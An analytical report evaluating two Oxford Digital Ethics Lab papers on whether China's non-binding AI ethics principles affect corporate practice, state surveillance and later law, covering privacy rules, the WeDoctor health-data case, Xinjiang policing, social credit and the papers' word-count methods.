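# Oxford Digital Ethics Lab scholars on whether China's AI ethics principles shape practice

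## China's AI ethics principles and the Oxford scholars who studied them

China's AI ethics principles are non-binding statements about how people should develop, supply, use and govern artificial intelligence. The main ones are the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, the Governance Principles of June 2019 and the Ethical Norms of September 2021. All three endorse privacy, fairness and respect for human rights, though the Chinese government also uses AI for surveillance on a very large scale. Between 2020 and 2022, scholars at the University of Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab published two papers that bear on whether the principles change what people in China do with AI.

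The Oxford scholars judged that the principles were vague and that little had come of them. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, judged that China's efforts had hardly gone beyond high-level principles "lacking implementation". Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, found the values so loosely defined that the Chinese Communist Party had wide latitude in interpreting them. They argued that even this latitude could not reconcile the values with the mass surveillance and detention of ethnic minorities. Neither paper reports a case in which the principles held back state surveillance, but neither was designed to measure such effects. Both are mainly readings of policy documents and other people's research, to which Hine and Floridi added word counts.

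### The 2017 Plan and its timetable for ethics

The principles derive from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), China's national AI strategy. The State Council, the country's chief administrative body, released it on 20 July 2017. Its best-known aim is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council set both industrial and ethical targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, gives the ethical target for 2020 as "initially establishing AI ethical norms, policies, and regulations in some areas". The target for 2025 was the "initial establishment" of AI laws, ethical norms and policy systems, and the target for 2030 was more comprehensive versions of all of them.

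Roberts and colleagues state the 2025 goal more strongly than the State Council does. In their summary, China would set initial norms by 2020, expand its ethical standards and codify them in law by 2025, and upgrade laws and standards further by 2030. For 2025, the State Council lists laws and ethical norms side by side, without promising that the norms will become law. The difference is small, but under the paraphrase China meets the target only if lawmakers have turned ethical standards into law, while under the original wording a first batch of AI laws and a separate ethics code would be enough.

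In the Plan's chapter on safeguards, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and tougher discipline for abuse of data and violations of privacy. But the heading of the main passage on ethics refers to norms "that promote the development of AI", and earlier in the Plan the State Council welcomed AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which it considered irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. So the tension the Oxford scholars describe between stated ethics and the monitoring of citizens was already in the founding text, nearly two years before the Beijing AI Principles appeared.

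China carries out plans of this kind through what political scientists call fragmented authoritarianism. As Hine and Floridi explain, the central government sets broad goals, shares power over them among central agencies, and leaves local governments to carry them out. Local politicians compete to do so because their promotions depend on economic performance. Roberts and colleagues point out, for example, that the Ministry of Science and Technology was supposed to coordinate the 2017 Plan, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the guidance for its first stage. They describe the Plan as a "wish list" from which companies and local governments can pick. An ethical principle written in Beijing must likewise pass through other ministries, provinces, cities and contractors, each with its own goals, before it affects a camera or a database.

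### Who wrote the principles

The Beijing AI Principles came first. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research body linking companies and universities, led their release on 25 May 2019. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* names Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as lead drafter. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the other bodies behind the document: Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industrial league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Seven of the fifteen principles cover research and development, three cover use, and five cover governance. One of the governance principles calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields and for active implementation, so the drafters evidently did not think their text was sufficient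 by itself.

A committee with closer ties to the state then issued the Governance Principles on 17 June 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019) reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up this National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee in March to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired it. Five of its seven members were academics, including Yi Zeng, whose involvement in both 2019 documents may help explain why they resemble each other. The other two were Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, a company known for facial recognition.

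On 25 September 2021 the same committee published the Ethical Norms, which Hine and Floridi call the "Specifications". The committee turned the eight Governance Principles into six basic requirements and added eighteen specific ones for people who manage, research, supply or use AI.

A 2018 white paper from China's standards administration also proposed three principles for AI: human interest, liability, and consistency of rights and responsibilities. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, proposed a framework in which AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. In May 2019 an industry alliance circulated a draft pledge on self-discipline. Danit Gal, in an essay for the research foundation Nesta, singled out the draft's call for companies to conduct ethical reviews as a step towards enforcement if the pledge materialised. The Personal Information Security Specification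 of 2018 is a voluntary privacy standard, not an ethics document.

### What the principles contain

The three main texts address much the same topics. The table follows the English version of the Beijing AI Principles, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the Governance Principles, and *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

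| | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles | Ethical Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Respect for privacy; informed consent; a way to revoke data and services | A right to know and to choose; limits on collecting, storing and using personal data; a way to revoke permission | A right to know about and consent to the use of personal data; no theft, leaking or illegal collection |
| Human rights | "Sufficient" respect for dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights | Respect for human rights, paired with "safeguarding societal security" | Respect for human rights, together with priority for the public interest |
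| Fairness | Systems as fair as possible, with less discrimination and bias | No bias or discrimination in data, algorithms or products; equal opportunity | Fair sharing of AI's benefits; help for vulnerable groups; alternatives to AI where necessary |
| Harmony | Cooperation across disciplines, sectors and borders | Harmony between humans and machines | Harmony between humans and machines, and harmony as a general aim |

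Most of this would look familiar in a European or American ethics code. The exception is harmony, a word with Confucian roots. Gal regards the idea of harmony between people and machines as unique among the world's AI principles. For surveillance, it matters more that the committee's documents pair human rights with other priorities. In the Governance Principles, the committee made respecting human rights and safeguarding societal security joint premises of AI development, but did not say which should prevail when they conflict. In the Ethical Norms, it told people to respect human rights, comply with national or regional ethics and give priority to the public interest. An official defending a camera network and a critic opposing it could therefore both quote either document.

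The Ethical Norms apply to the state, at least on paper. Article 2 extends them to "management activities", which include strategic planning, policy-making and supervision. Article 7 prohibits the improper use of power to infringe people's legal rights, according to the full text in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, nonetheless classes the document as applying mainly to the private sector. This is partly justified, because most of the concrete duties fall on developers and suppliers. For example, they must tell users when a product contains AI and give them a simple way to switch it off.

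None of the three documents has the force of law. The Beijing AI Principles were offered "as an initiative". The Governance Principles list what the parties to AI development "should" do, and AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes them as "aspirational". CSET notes that the Ethical Norms contain no method of enforcement and no punishment for violations. Under Article 23, the committee explains the norms and guides their implementation, but it has no power to investigate or fine, and the text names nobody to receive complaints. Article 24 merely allows government departments, companies and universities to write more specific rules. Di Toro's *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (2026) treats official Chinese documents of this type as "soft laws", in contrast to binding regulation.

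The principles still have government backing. Di Toro notes that the expert committee sits under the government office that promotes the 2017 Plan, and according to Gal, the science ministry backed both 2019 sets of principles. Chinese companies have reason to pay attention to what a ministry wants, whether or not they face a penalty for ignoring it.

### The Digital Ethics Lab and the two papers

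The philosopher Luciano Floridi led the Digital Ethics Lab, a research group at the Oxford Internet Institute, which is the university's department for the study of the internet and society. He is the only author the two papers share. His co-authors on the first were Huw Roberts, Josh Cowls, Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Vincent Wang. All of them gave the institute as their address except Wang, who belonged to Oxford's computer science department. Emmie Hine, the second paper's lead author, studied computer science and Chinese, then took a master's degree at the institute with a thesis comparing American and Chinese AI governance.

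Members of the two teams also worked together on *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), which compared the Chinese and European strategies and included Hine and Floridi among its co-authors. The two teams' papers are therefore best read as successive statements from one group of researchers, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

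Floridi and Hine, who wrote the second paper, have since left Oxford. Floridi already had a post at the University of Bologna when the paper appeared, and later also joined Yale University's Digital Ethics Center. Hine took a doctorate at Bologna and KU Leuven and also worked at the Yale centre. By June 2026, according to a ChinaFile biography, Hine was studying Chinese AI governance at the Safe AI Forum, a research organisation.

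Both papers appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, and each has two publication dates. The paper by Roberts and colleagues went online on 17 June 2020 and into an issue in 2021. Hine and Floridi's went online on 25 June 2022 and into an issue in 2024. The online dates are a better guide than the issue dates to what the scholars could have known, and the dates on which the journal received and accepted the manuscripts are better still.

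Roberts and colleagues submitted their paper on 21 September 2019, three months after the Governance Principles came out, and the journal accepted the final version on 17 May 2020. When they wrote that the principles lacked implementation, the oldest of the three main sets was not quite a year old and the Ethical Norms did not exist. Few ethics codes would have had much effect in so short a time. Hine and Floridi submitted their paper on 10 November 2021, about six weeks after the Ethical Norms appeared, and had until April 2022 to revise it. They could therefore judge how specific the new wording was, and found it still quite broad, but they could hardly have observed its effects.

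### Three ways in which principles might shape practice

A text without legal force may still change what companies do, what the state does with AI, or what later law says. These categories are this report's own, and neither Oxford paper uses them. Separating them is useful because the evidence differs for each, and a general verdict that the principles "work" or "fail" can hide a mixed result.

Any effect of the principles would probably appear first in companies. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent belonged to the league behind the Beijing AI Principles, and people from JD.com and Megvii helped to write the Governance Principles. But signing principles takes little effort, so better evidence would be a product that a company withdrew or redesigned on ethical grounds, or an internal ethics committee with the power to stop a project.

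For the state, the equivalent would be a police force, court or city government that gave up or narrowed a system because it conflicted with the principles. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since security agencies rarely explain what they decided not to build, so the failure to find a case is weaker evidence than it looks. The Oxford scholars mostly rely on much stronger evidence, the continued operation of systems that plainly contradict the principles. Roberts and colleagues also describe how the government chose Alibaba to lead the development of smart cities, where much of the spending goes on surveillance, so a firm that endorses an ethics code may also be building what the code seems to forbid.

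Any effect on later law would be slower, but Chinese officials and experts openly hoped for it. When the Governance Principles came out, experts quoted by Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, expected them to guide lawmakers as well as scientists. Binding rules have since appeared on several of the same subjects, and according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*, rules on the ethics review of AI projects reached a final trial version in April 2026. This overlap is weak evidence that the principles influenced the rules, because the 2017 Plan had already called for both norms and laws, and regulators could have worked from the Plan without reading the principles. Borrowed wording or shared drafters would be stronger evidence. Even a law based on the principles might bind only companies and place no new limits on the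 police.

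## What policy and law show: Roberts and colleagues, 2021

Roberts and colleagues organised their paper around the 2017 Plan and read it alongside other Chinese policies and laws. For evidence of what was happening in practice, they relied on academic research, think-tank reports and journalism. Their latest sources date from spring 2020. They report no interviews or fieldwork, and they did not examine any AI system themselves. They mainly wanted to explain what the Chinese government hoped to gain from AI and where it might draw ethical limits.

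The scholars could find the exemptions in a privacy law by reading it, but they could learn little from documents about what engineers or a county police bureau did after an ethics code came out. For that, they depended on whatever reporters and other researchers had happened to investigate.

Roberts and colleagues concluded that the principles lacked implementation and that China's efforts to define ethical norms were still at a "fledgling stage". They reached this view by looking closely at privacy and medical ethics, which they considered two of the most mature areas of debate and treated as a guide to the limits China might eventually set. They did not check each principle against practice, so their evidence is much better on privacy than on, say, algorithmic discrimination.

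### A voluntary privacy standard that companies obeyed

Every set of AI principles the scholars describe includes a commitment to protect privacy, and the Chinese public evidently wanted that protection. In 2018 Robin Li, co-founder of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience, safety and efficiency, and social media users responded angrily. Roberts and colleagues also cite a survey in which 85% of people had experienced a data leak.

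The government's main response, in their account, was the Personal Information Security Specification, which a national technical committee wrote to add detail to the general privacy rules of the 2017 Cybersecurity Law. The committee defined sensitive personal information very broadly, to include even data that could damage someone's reputation. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, judged some of the provisions more onerous than those of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One of the drafters rejected the comparison because the Specification was only meant to help companies follow existing law.

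Companies took the Specification seriously even though it was voluntary. Chinese regulators often use certification schemes to give voluntary standards some force, and Tencent Cloud and the payment service Alipay both obtained privacy certificates. Roberts and colleagues also report that Baidu and Alipay had to overhaul their data policies because they had not complied with the "spirit" of the Specification.

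This is the paper's best evidence that a non-binding text changed what companies did. But the Specification was a privacy standard issued before the AI principles existed, so the case is not direct evidence about them. The dates also make it doubtful how much the Specification did by itself. It took effect on 1 May 2018, according to *Where are we now with data protection law in China* (2019), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024), a legal study of why China protects privacy, dates the internet regulator's rebuke of Alipay's owner, Ant, to January 2018, after Ant had automatically enrolled users in its private credit-scoring scheme. This is probably the episode Roberts and colleagues had in mind. If so, the Cybersecurity Law was already in force at the time but the Specification was not, which may be why the complaint concerned the Specification's "spirit".

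Freshfields adds that breaching the Specification carries no direct penalty, but government agencies use it to judge whether companies are obeying the binding rules. So a voluntary text can change company behaviour in China when regulators use it to judge compliance with a law they are willing to enforce. Roberts and colleagues describe no link of this kind between the AI principles and any law.

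### Why the rules do not restrain the state

Chinese privacy rules contain exemptions for security, health and "significant public interests". Roberts and colleagues consider these loopholes more important than the Specification's voluntary status, because nobody outside the government can effectively challenge how officials use them. The legislature supervises the courts and has legal supremacy over them, which in practice gives the Communist Party control of the courts. A citizen who doubts that a camera network serves a significant public interest therefore cannot take the question to an independent judge.

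The scholars call the result a "dual ecosystem", in which the government reprimands technology companies for their handling of personal data while collecting large amounts of it itself. They conclude that China protects the privacy of "a specific type of consumer" but leaves citizens in general exposed to the state. Even the protection against companies may have gaps. The government relies on firms such as Alibaba and Tencent to carry out its programmes, and the scholars suspect it tacitly endorses intrusive data collection when this serves its interests.

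The GDPR also lets organisations process personal data in the public interest without consent, and Roberts and colleagues concede that the legislation defines this ground poorly. But they argue that European courts can interpret the exemption and, through judicial review, strike down legislation that goes too far, whereas in China only the government can decide what such wording means.

The reply is convincing, though their example is weak. They cite a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice that helped define "legitimate interest", which is a separate ground for processing data. A judgment against a government surveillance programme would have supported the point better.

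They also overlook a check that does not depend on courts. In 2019, as Jia recounts, a commission of China's national legislature reviewed regulations in Gansu and Inner Mongolia that let traffic police search drivers' phone records after an accident. It found that the regulations violated citizens' freedom and privacy of correspondence, and the local legislatures removed them. So Chinese institutions could restrain police surveillance even then. But in this case central authorities were correcting local governments over traffic accidents, and the constitution makes exceptions for state security and criminal investigation, which account for most of the surveillance that worries the Oxford scholars.

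### WeDoctor and the case for sharing health data

The most detailed example in the paper comes from rural health care. WeDoctor, a company backed by Tencent, was one of 130 firms that agreed with local governments to give villagers free check-ups, including blood pressure readings, electrocardiograms, and urine and blood tests. The results were automatically linked to a personal identification number and uploaded to WeDoctor's cloud without the patient's consent, and the company used them to train its AI products. One product suggests diagnoses and treatments to village doctors, using a database of more than 5,000 symptoms and 2,000 diseases.

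Roberts and colleagues first try to see the scheme as its Chinese defenders might. China had about 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.4 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Chinese health policy prioritizes rural areas and the health of the whole population, and the government treats medical data as a national resource. The scholars cite the "duty of easy rescue", the principle that people ought to help others when doing so poses little threat to themselves. If confidentiality rules keep the data safe, sharing it may pose little risk to a villager and help many other patients.

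They still reject the practice. They argue that a fair system must balance individual and social needs, but that protecting individuals too much is easier to correct than overriding them, because people can agree to share more but have no comparable remedy when they are overridden. This is a good argument for asking permission, though the scholars do not consider the patients who would lose out if too few people agreed. Their account of the risk is also incomplete. They write that such practices involve anonymisation, but do not explain how this fits with records tied to an identification number, or when the names are removed.

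WeDoctor's check-ups clearly conflict with the Beijing AI Principles, which call for informed consent. But the scholars took the case from a 2019 article in *Wired*, and the scheme probably began before either of that year's sets of principles appeared. The case is a good example of a practice the principles would have to change, but Roberts and colleagues do not report whether WeDoctor later began asking for consent, so it cannot show whether the principles changed anything.

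### Policing, courts and social credit

Roberts and colleagues look to policing for evidence of how the state itself uses AI. About half of the world's smart cities are in China, and their surveillance technologies include facial recognition and cloud computing for ordinary police work. The scholars consider the evidence from Xinjiang clearer and more troubling. Authorities there use facial recognition and phone apps to track Uyghurs, whom the government portrays as potential dissidents or terrorists. The scholars rely on Human Rights Watch's examination of a police app for this account.

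Courts were also adopting AI. Some systems found similar past cases for judges to consult, while others alerted a judge's superiors to judgments that departed from such cases. The aim was to make rulings more consistent and reduce corruption, but users said the technology was still too imprecise. If it improves, it could also make judges easier to supervise, which would be unlikely to help them stand up to the government on privacy.

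Roberts and colleagues describe social credit more cautiously than many Western journalists did at the time. They found national blacklists, local schemes and private company programmes, most of them unconnected, rather than a single national system that scored every citizen. Some local trials used little more than pen and paper. Public complaints had led some local governments to revise their criteria. A national survey had found high approval, but the scholars doubted that it measured support, partly because of how its researchers had translated "social credit system".

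The scholars still saw serious risks. Fuzhou, for example, included "employment strength" in its scores and judged it partly by whether a person was hard-working and conscientious. Agreements between the authorities and private companies could stop blacklisted people from flying. But where the underlying laws were vague enough to be used to punish free speech, the scholars blamed the political and legal system more than social credit itself.

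This caution makes the paper more reliable, but it also limits what we can learn about the AI principles from social credit. A blacklist kept on paper may be unjust, but it does not breach a code for artificial intelligence. The scholars were partly looking ahead, since they thought some form of social credit would probably become central to AI-enabled government. Smart-city policing and Xinjiang are much better tests because the police there were already using AI.

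### Understanding China and judging it

In discussing WeDoctor, the scholars follow a method they explain in their conclusion. They try to understand Chinese policy "from within", through the country's needs, culture and institutions, and then evaluate it by standards they regard as universal, above all human rights. This order is meant to keep them from condemning a policy without knowing why people support it, or excusing it because it has support. They also cite work by Joseph Chan that defends human rights from a Confucian perspective, so in their view the standard need not come from the West.

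Roberts and colleagues go too far in describing the nature and scope of human rights as "universally accepted and cherished". MERICS, a German institute that studies China, warns in its 2021 report *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* that the phrase "human rights" in the Governance Principles does not imply support for liberal democratic values. The institute explains that China's leaders rank national security and stability above personal privacy and individual rights, so they see no contradiction in promoting AI ethics while using AI against a group they regard as a threat.

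This weakens the claim of universal agreement more than it weakens the criticism, because one can hold that people have a right to privacy whether or not the Party accepts it. The scholars also hardly need an outside standard on privacy, since China's own principles include promises of consent and limits on data collection.

### The prediction about government intrusion

Roberts and colleagues thought it unlikely that China would codify privacy protections against government intrusion "in the near future". On 20 August 2021, fifteen months after the journal accepted their paper, Chinese lawmakers passed the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect that November.

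Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. The law explicitly covers state bodies, as the full text shows in the translation by Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Article 34 confines them to their legal powers and to the data they need for their statutory duties. But the law gives them a great deal of room:

| Subject | What the law requires of state bodies | What limits the protection |
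|---|---|---|
| Consent | Consent, or another lawful basis for using the data (Article 13) | Statutory duties are such a basis, so no consent is necessary |
| Notice | Telling people about the use of their data (Article 35) | No notice if the law requires secrecy or if notice would impede official duties |
| Public cameras | Use only as public security requires, with clear signs (Article 26) | Public security is the police's usual reason for installing cameras |
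| Access | Letting people see and copy their data (Article 45) | The same exceptions as for notice |
| Violations | Correction of the fault and sanctions for responsible staff (Article 68) | Superior bodies or regulators, themselves part of the state, order the correction |

The law also lets people sue when an organisation rejects a request to exercise their rights, and lets public prosecutors sue when a violation affects many people. It was doubtful from the start whether such suits could restrain the government. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), which analysed the draft law, called the law's application to state bodies "largely aspirational" at that point. Chinese courts cannot hear administrative suits about national defence or foreign policy, and they are reluctant to rule on national security. The draft barred state bodies from passing personal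 data to one another without consent or legal authority, but lawmakers left this clause out of the final section on state bodies, so only the law's general rules on sharing apply.

Early cases support these doubts. In August 2023, Jia searched the national database of court decisions for the law and found 165 entries, including 83 criminal cases, 50 civil cases and only one administrative case, the category for suits against government agencies. The database is incomplete and the sample unrepresentative, but the imbalance is striking. In the cases Jia describes, state bodies were typically disciplined for publishing personal details by accident. For example, an agricultural bureau in Jiangxi put the bank accounts and phone numbers of more than a thousand farmers online. Jia found no similar pattern of discipline for intrusive surveillance. When individuals' privacy claims conflicted with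 state interests, courts dismissed them.

Roberts and colleagues were largely right that surveillance would face little restraint, but they misjudged what China would write into law. They underestimated the government's willingness to accept duties it could mostly avoid. Jia's explanation is that China's leaders used privacy law to win public support by presenting the central government as the people's protector against thieves, greedy companies and careless local officials. On this view, the consumer protections help maintain the surveillance state by softening criticism of the government's own intrusions.

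The 2021 privacy law is poor evidence that the AI principles influenced legislation. Jia reports that scholars working for a State Council office began drafting a comprehensive privacy law in 2003, sixteen years before the Beijing AI Principles. That draft stalled, but lawmakers and ministries added privacy rules piece by piece in the following years, and the 2021 law built on those rules.

### Later work by the group and by others

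Roberts and colleagues later compared the AI strategies of China and the European Union in a 2023 paper in *The Information Society*. They characterised China's strategy by its focus on innovation and a newer emphasis on "common prosperity", and the EU's by its protection of fundamental rights. They also recommended policies to both sides and looked for areas where each could learn from the other. The contrast fits the earlier paper's account of a Chinese government that puts social benefit ahead of individual rights. But it concerns the strategies' aims, so it adds little to what we know about whether Chinese organisations follow the ethics principles.

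MERICS provides more independent support. Two years after the Governance Principles came out, its researchers found that a "large gap" remained between broad principles and practice. They thought other countries had such a gap too, but that China's was particularly pronounced because the Party sees AI as a core means of political control. Both studies relied on translations from DigiChina and on research by Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI, so they are not entirely independent of each other. But MERICS also reviewed Chinese academic papers and looked more closely at companies.

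Roberts and colleagues found more progress in particular industries than the Oxford verdict might suggest. In health care, authorities had issued about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria relevant to AI. Most dealt with data security and treated medical AI as equipment, which left problems such as biased algorithms unaddressed. The existing medical ethics committees also didn't cover technology firms, which build most of the AI systems used in health care. This gap could matter in cases like WeDoctor's.

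MERICS found that Baidu, Tencent and Megvii had all published ethics principles, but that few firms had turned such commitments into concrete procedures. Megvii was an exception, at least on paper. It had set up an AI ethics committee that could investigate internally and make recommendations to the board, but one of the international members it listed said he had never joined.

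## What word counts and stated values show: Hine and Floridi, 2022

Roberts and colleagues compared Chinese rules with what reporters and researchers had found in villages, courts and police stations. Hine and Floridi worked mostly with government texts to learn what kind of society the Chinese and American governments hoped to build with AI, why their visions differed, and whether the two countries could still cooperate. The effect of China's ethics principles was a side question, which they answered by interpreting the principles rather than counting words.

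### The documents and the methods

Hine and Floridi collected 48 documents. Sixteen were American, dating from the end of Barack Obama's presidency to the start of Joe Biden's. Another 28 were AI plans from Chinese provinces, autonomous regions and cities. Only four were national Chinese documents: the 2017 Plan, the industry ministry's Three-Year Action Plan for carrying it out, a 2018 white paper on AI standards, and excerpts from the Five-Year Plan of 2021.

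Their main tool was tf-idf, short for "term frequency-inverse document frequency", which picks out words that are unusually prominent in a document. A common version multiplies a term's share of the document's words by the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the term. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary plan of 1,000 words in a collection of 100 documents.

| Word | Uses in the plan | Documents containing it | Calculation | Score |
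|---|---|---|---|---|
| development | 30 | 100 | 0.03 × ln(100/100) | 0 |
| innovation | 20 | 50 | 0.02 × ln(100/50) | 0.014 |
| speech | 10 | 5 | 0.01 × ln(100/5) | 0.030 |

"Speech" scores highest although it is the least frequent of the three, because few other documents contain it. Hine and Floridi listed the 20 highest-scoring terms in each document. They also used a Google service to rate how positive or negative each text was and how much emotion it contained. A matching program compared the local Chinese plans with the Action Plan and flagged passages in which at least 70% of the characters were the same.

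### Innovation, applications and copied plans

The Chinese national documents were mostly positive in tone and heavily emphasized "innovation" and words for applied technology. The local plans stressed both even more. The American documents used more emotional language and contained more about the rival country. The full report of the US National Security Commission on AI mentions China 205 times, while only one of the four national Chinese documents mentions America. It does so eight times, usually alongside the EU or Japan.

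Hine and Floridi also concluded that the Chinese documents were more consistent in focus, because seven words appeared in at least 75% of them and no word was that common in the American set. They don't specify which Chinese documents they mean, but the claim comes right after figures for the four national ones. If they mean those four, a word had to appear in at least three Chinese documents or twelve American ones to reach 75%. If every word had an even chance of appearing in each document, the two sets would be equally consistent, but a word would reach that threshold about 31% of the time in the Chinese set and about 4% of the time in the American set.

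Another of their figures supports the conclusion better. The top-20 lists for the four Chinese documents contained 53 different terms, or 13.25 per document, and the lists for the sixteen American documents contained 206, or 12.9 per document. Terms normally repeat more as lists are added, so the American average would have been much lower if those documents had been as uniform as the Chinese ones. American policy probably was more varied, but it came from three presidents, Congress and the Pentagon, whereas one of the four Chinese documents was written to carry out another. Even this comparison is rough, because the scholars used different software for each language and did not identify the larger collections against which they measured how rare a word was.

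The matching program found 544 passages of at least four characters that the local plans shared with the Action Plan. Of these, 126 were just "by 2020". Hine and Floridi call the other 418 substantial, which is about 15 per local document. The count is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem, because "artificial intelligence" is itself four characters long in Chinese. Hine and Floridi also located the provincial plans by searching for each province's name and "new generation artificial intelligence", a phrase from the national plan's title, so they were more likely to find plans that echoed the national wording.

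The longer passages are better evidence. Shenzhen and Nansha copied a whole section on health-care research, and Guangzhou and Hubei copied one on industrial ecosystems. Hine and Floridi suggest that the local plans may partly be a "box-ticking exercise" to show loyalty to the Party. That is plausible, but officials sincerely carrying out a national plan would probably do some copying too.

The results were mixed. Hunan appears to have reached its target of a 10 billion yuan AI industry a year early, while Heilongjiang, a poorer province, was likely to miss its target of 5 billion. Hine and Floridi also count a tool for diagnosing oesophageal cancer among Guangdong's successes, but the news report they cite for it dates from 2017, a year before the province published its plan.

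None of the copied passages Hine and Floridi describe concerns ethics. If local politicians made only a token effort on industrial policy, which affects their promotions, they presumably had even less reason to work hard on ethics principles. But this is a guess, because Hine and Floridi did not search the local plans for wording from the principles.

### Ethics outside the count

Hine and Floridi's word counts do not include the Beijing AI Principles, the Governance Principles or the Ethical Norms, but they do include a US House resolution supporting ethical guidelines for AI and a US executive order on trustworthy AI in government. So if Chinese policy looks more industrial in the word counts, that is partly due to the choice of documents.

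Hine and Floridi also tracked how American vocabulary changed between administrations and reported a fall in ethics terms under Donald Trump. Their word list for this comparison includes "privacy", "diversity" and "safety", but not "ethics", "rights", "fairness" or "values". They present their counts as a "more objective grounding" for their reading of the documents. The counts partly support their claims about industrial strategy, but their claims about the Chinese ethics principles depend on interpretation alone.

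### Reading "harmony" and "human values"

Two sets of principles from 2019 use *hexie*, the modern word for harmony. Hine and Floridi break its two characters into their components, which include "grain", "mouth", "words" and "all", and infer that harmony requires people to express compatible opinions. The components of an ancient character are poor evidence of what a committee meant in 2019. Their policy evidence is stronger. Both the 2017 Plan and the Five-Year Plan treat social stability as a goal, and the Five-Year Plan uses the slogan "within stability, seek progress". Hine and Floridi conclude that harmony links human flourishing to public order, so that China can have disruptive technology while keeping society stable.

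This interpretation fits the Governance Principles, where the committee put "societal security" and human rights under harmony, but it fits the Beijing AI Principles much less well, because harmony there mainly concerns cooperation.

The word later became less prominent. In *China's Incoming AI Ethics Leadership Push*, a late 2023 essay, Hine points out that the Ethical Norms have "enhance human well-being" where the Governance Principles had "harmony and friendship", and considers the newer document much closer to the OECD's AI principles. In the 2022 paper, however, Hine and Floridi wrote that the Ethical Norms repeated "harmony and friendship". Both statements are partly right, because the committee changed the heading but kept a call for harmony between humans and machines in the text.

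The drafters of the 2019 principles also wanted AI to conform to human values, but did not define them. Hine and Floridi think that either "humanity" means people who support the Party, or the drafters assumed that everyone has the same values. In both cases, the Party has considerable latitude to decide what the principles require. Hine and Floridi still see in the Ethical Norms an active commitment to a national code of ethics, though the Party determines what counts as promoting human well-being. Because China also wants to lead the world in AI governance, they expect it to try to define such values for other countries.

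A vaguely worded principle can still have an effect, because regulators or companies can define it more precisely later, as happened with many broad terms in Western law. The argument about latitude is about who interprets the wording, and on that point it supports what Roberts and colleagues found in privacy law, where nobody outside the government could effectively challenge how it interpreted an exemption.

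Hine and Floridi set a limit to this latitude. They start from ethical pluralism, the view that some values are desirable everywhere while different cultures may interpret others in their own way. A pluralist might accept some mass data collection as a genuine public safety measure, but they hold that no interpretation of "human values, ethics, and morality" can justify the profiling, mass surveillance and detention of Uyghurs and other minorities.

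An official could reply that these measures protect the public from terrorism, and appealing to undefined human values would not settle the argument. But the contradiction is even clearer than Hine and Floridi make it, because the Governance Principles also reject discrimination, which is a more specific commitment. A system that singles people out by ethnicity violates it whatever "harmony" means.

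### Undefined American values

Hine and Floridi are nearly as critical of the phrase "American values", which the first Trump administration attached to its AI policy. A government website included privacy among these values, while the 2019 executive order on AI seemed to treat privacy as separate from them. A 2020 annual report listed privacy, civil rights and civil liberties under "our Nation's values". The scholars call the phrase a "nebulous, nationalistic rallying cry" against China. They add that a later executive order on trustworthy AI used "trustworthy" only in its title and otherwise aimed to get the public to trust AI enough to use it.

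Hine and Floridi are more favorable to Biden than to Trump. A relaunched government website under Biden listed freedom, human rights, the rule of law, stable institutions, privacy, intellectual property and opportunity, and they welcomed this as a "long-overdue definition" and a solid grounding for policy. But the list is almost the same as the one on Trump's website, with civil rights and civil liberties added. If the list was mere rhetoric under Trump, adding two items can't have made it a foundation for policy under Biden, though his other policies may have made it more credible.

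A larger imbalance is that Hine and Floridi test China's stated values against its treatment of Uyghurs, but test America's mainly against other American documents. They don't examine how American police or intelligence agencies use AI, so the paper can't show whether the gap between principles and practice is wider in China than in the United States. This imbalance does not excuse anything in Xinjiang.

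### Confucianism and the interests of the Party

Hine and Floridi explain the two visions through older traditions. For the American vision, they cite Max Weber's account of the Protestant ethic, with its emphasis on individual work and success, and the "technological sublime", a national pride in achievements such as the railroad. They think these traditions encourage free markets, light regulation and a belief in American superiority.

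On the Chinese side, Hine and Floridi point to Confucianism, in which people respect a hierarchy of relationships and the government guides society as a father traditionally guides a family. Harmony in this tradition is a continuing process of balancing competing claims. They see Confucian influence in China's paternalistic draft rules for recommendation algorithms and in surveillance systems that favour recall over precision, so that the police accept more false alarms to miss fewer suspects.

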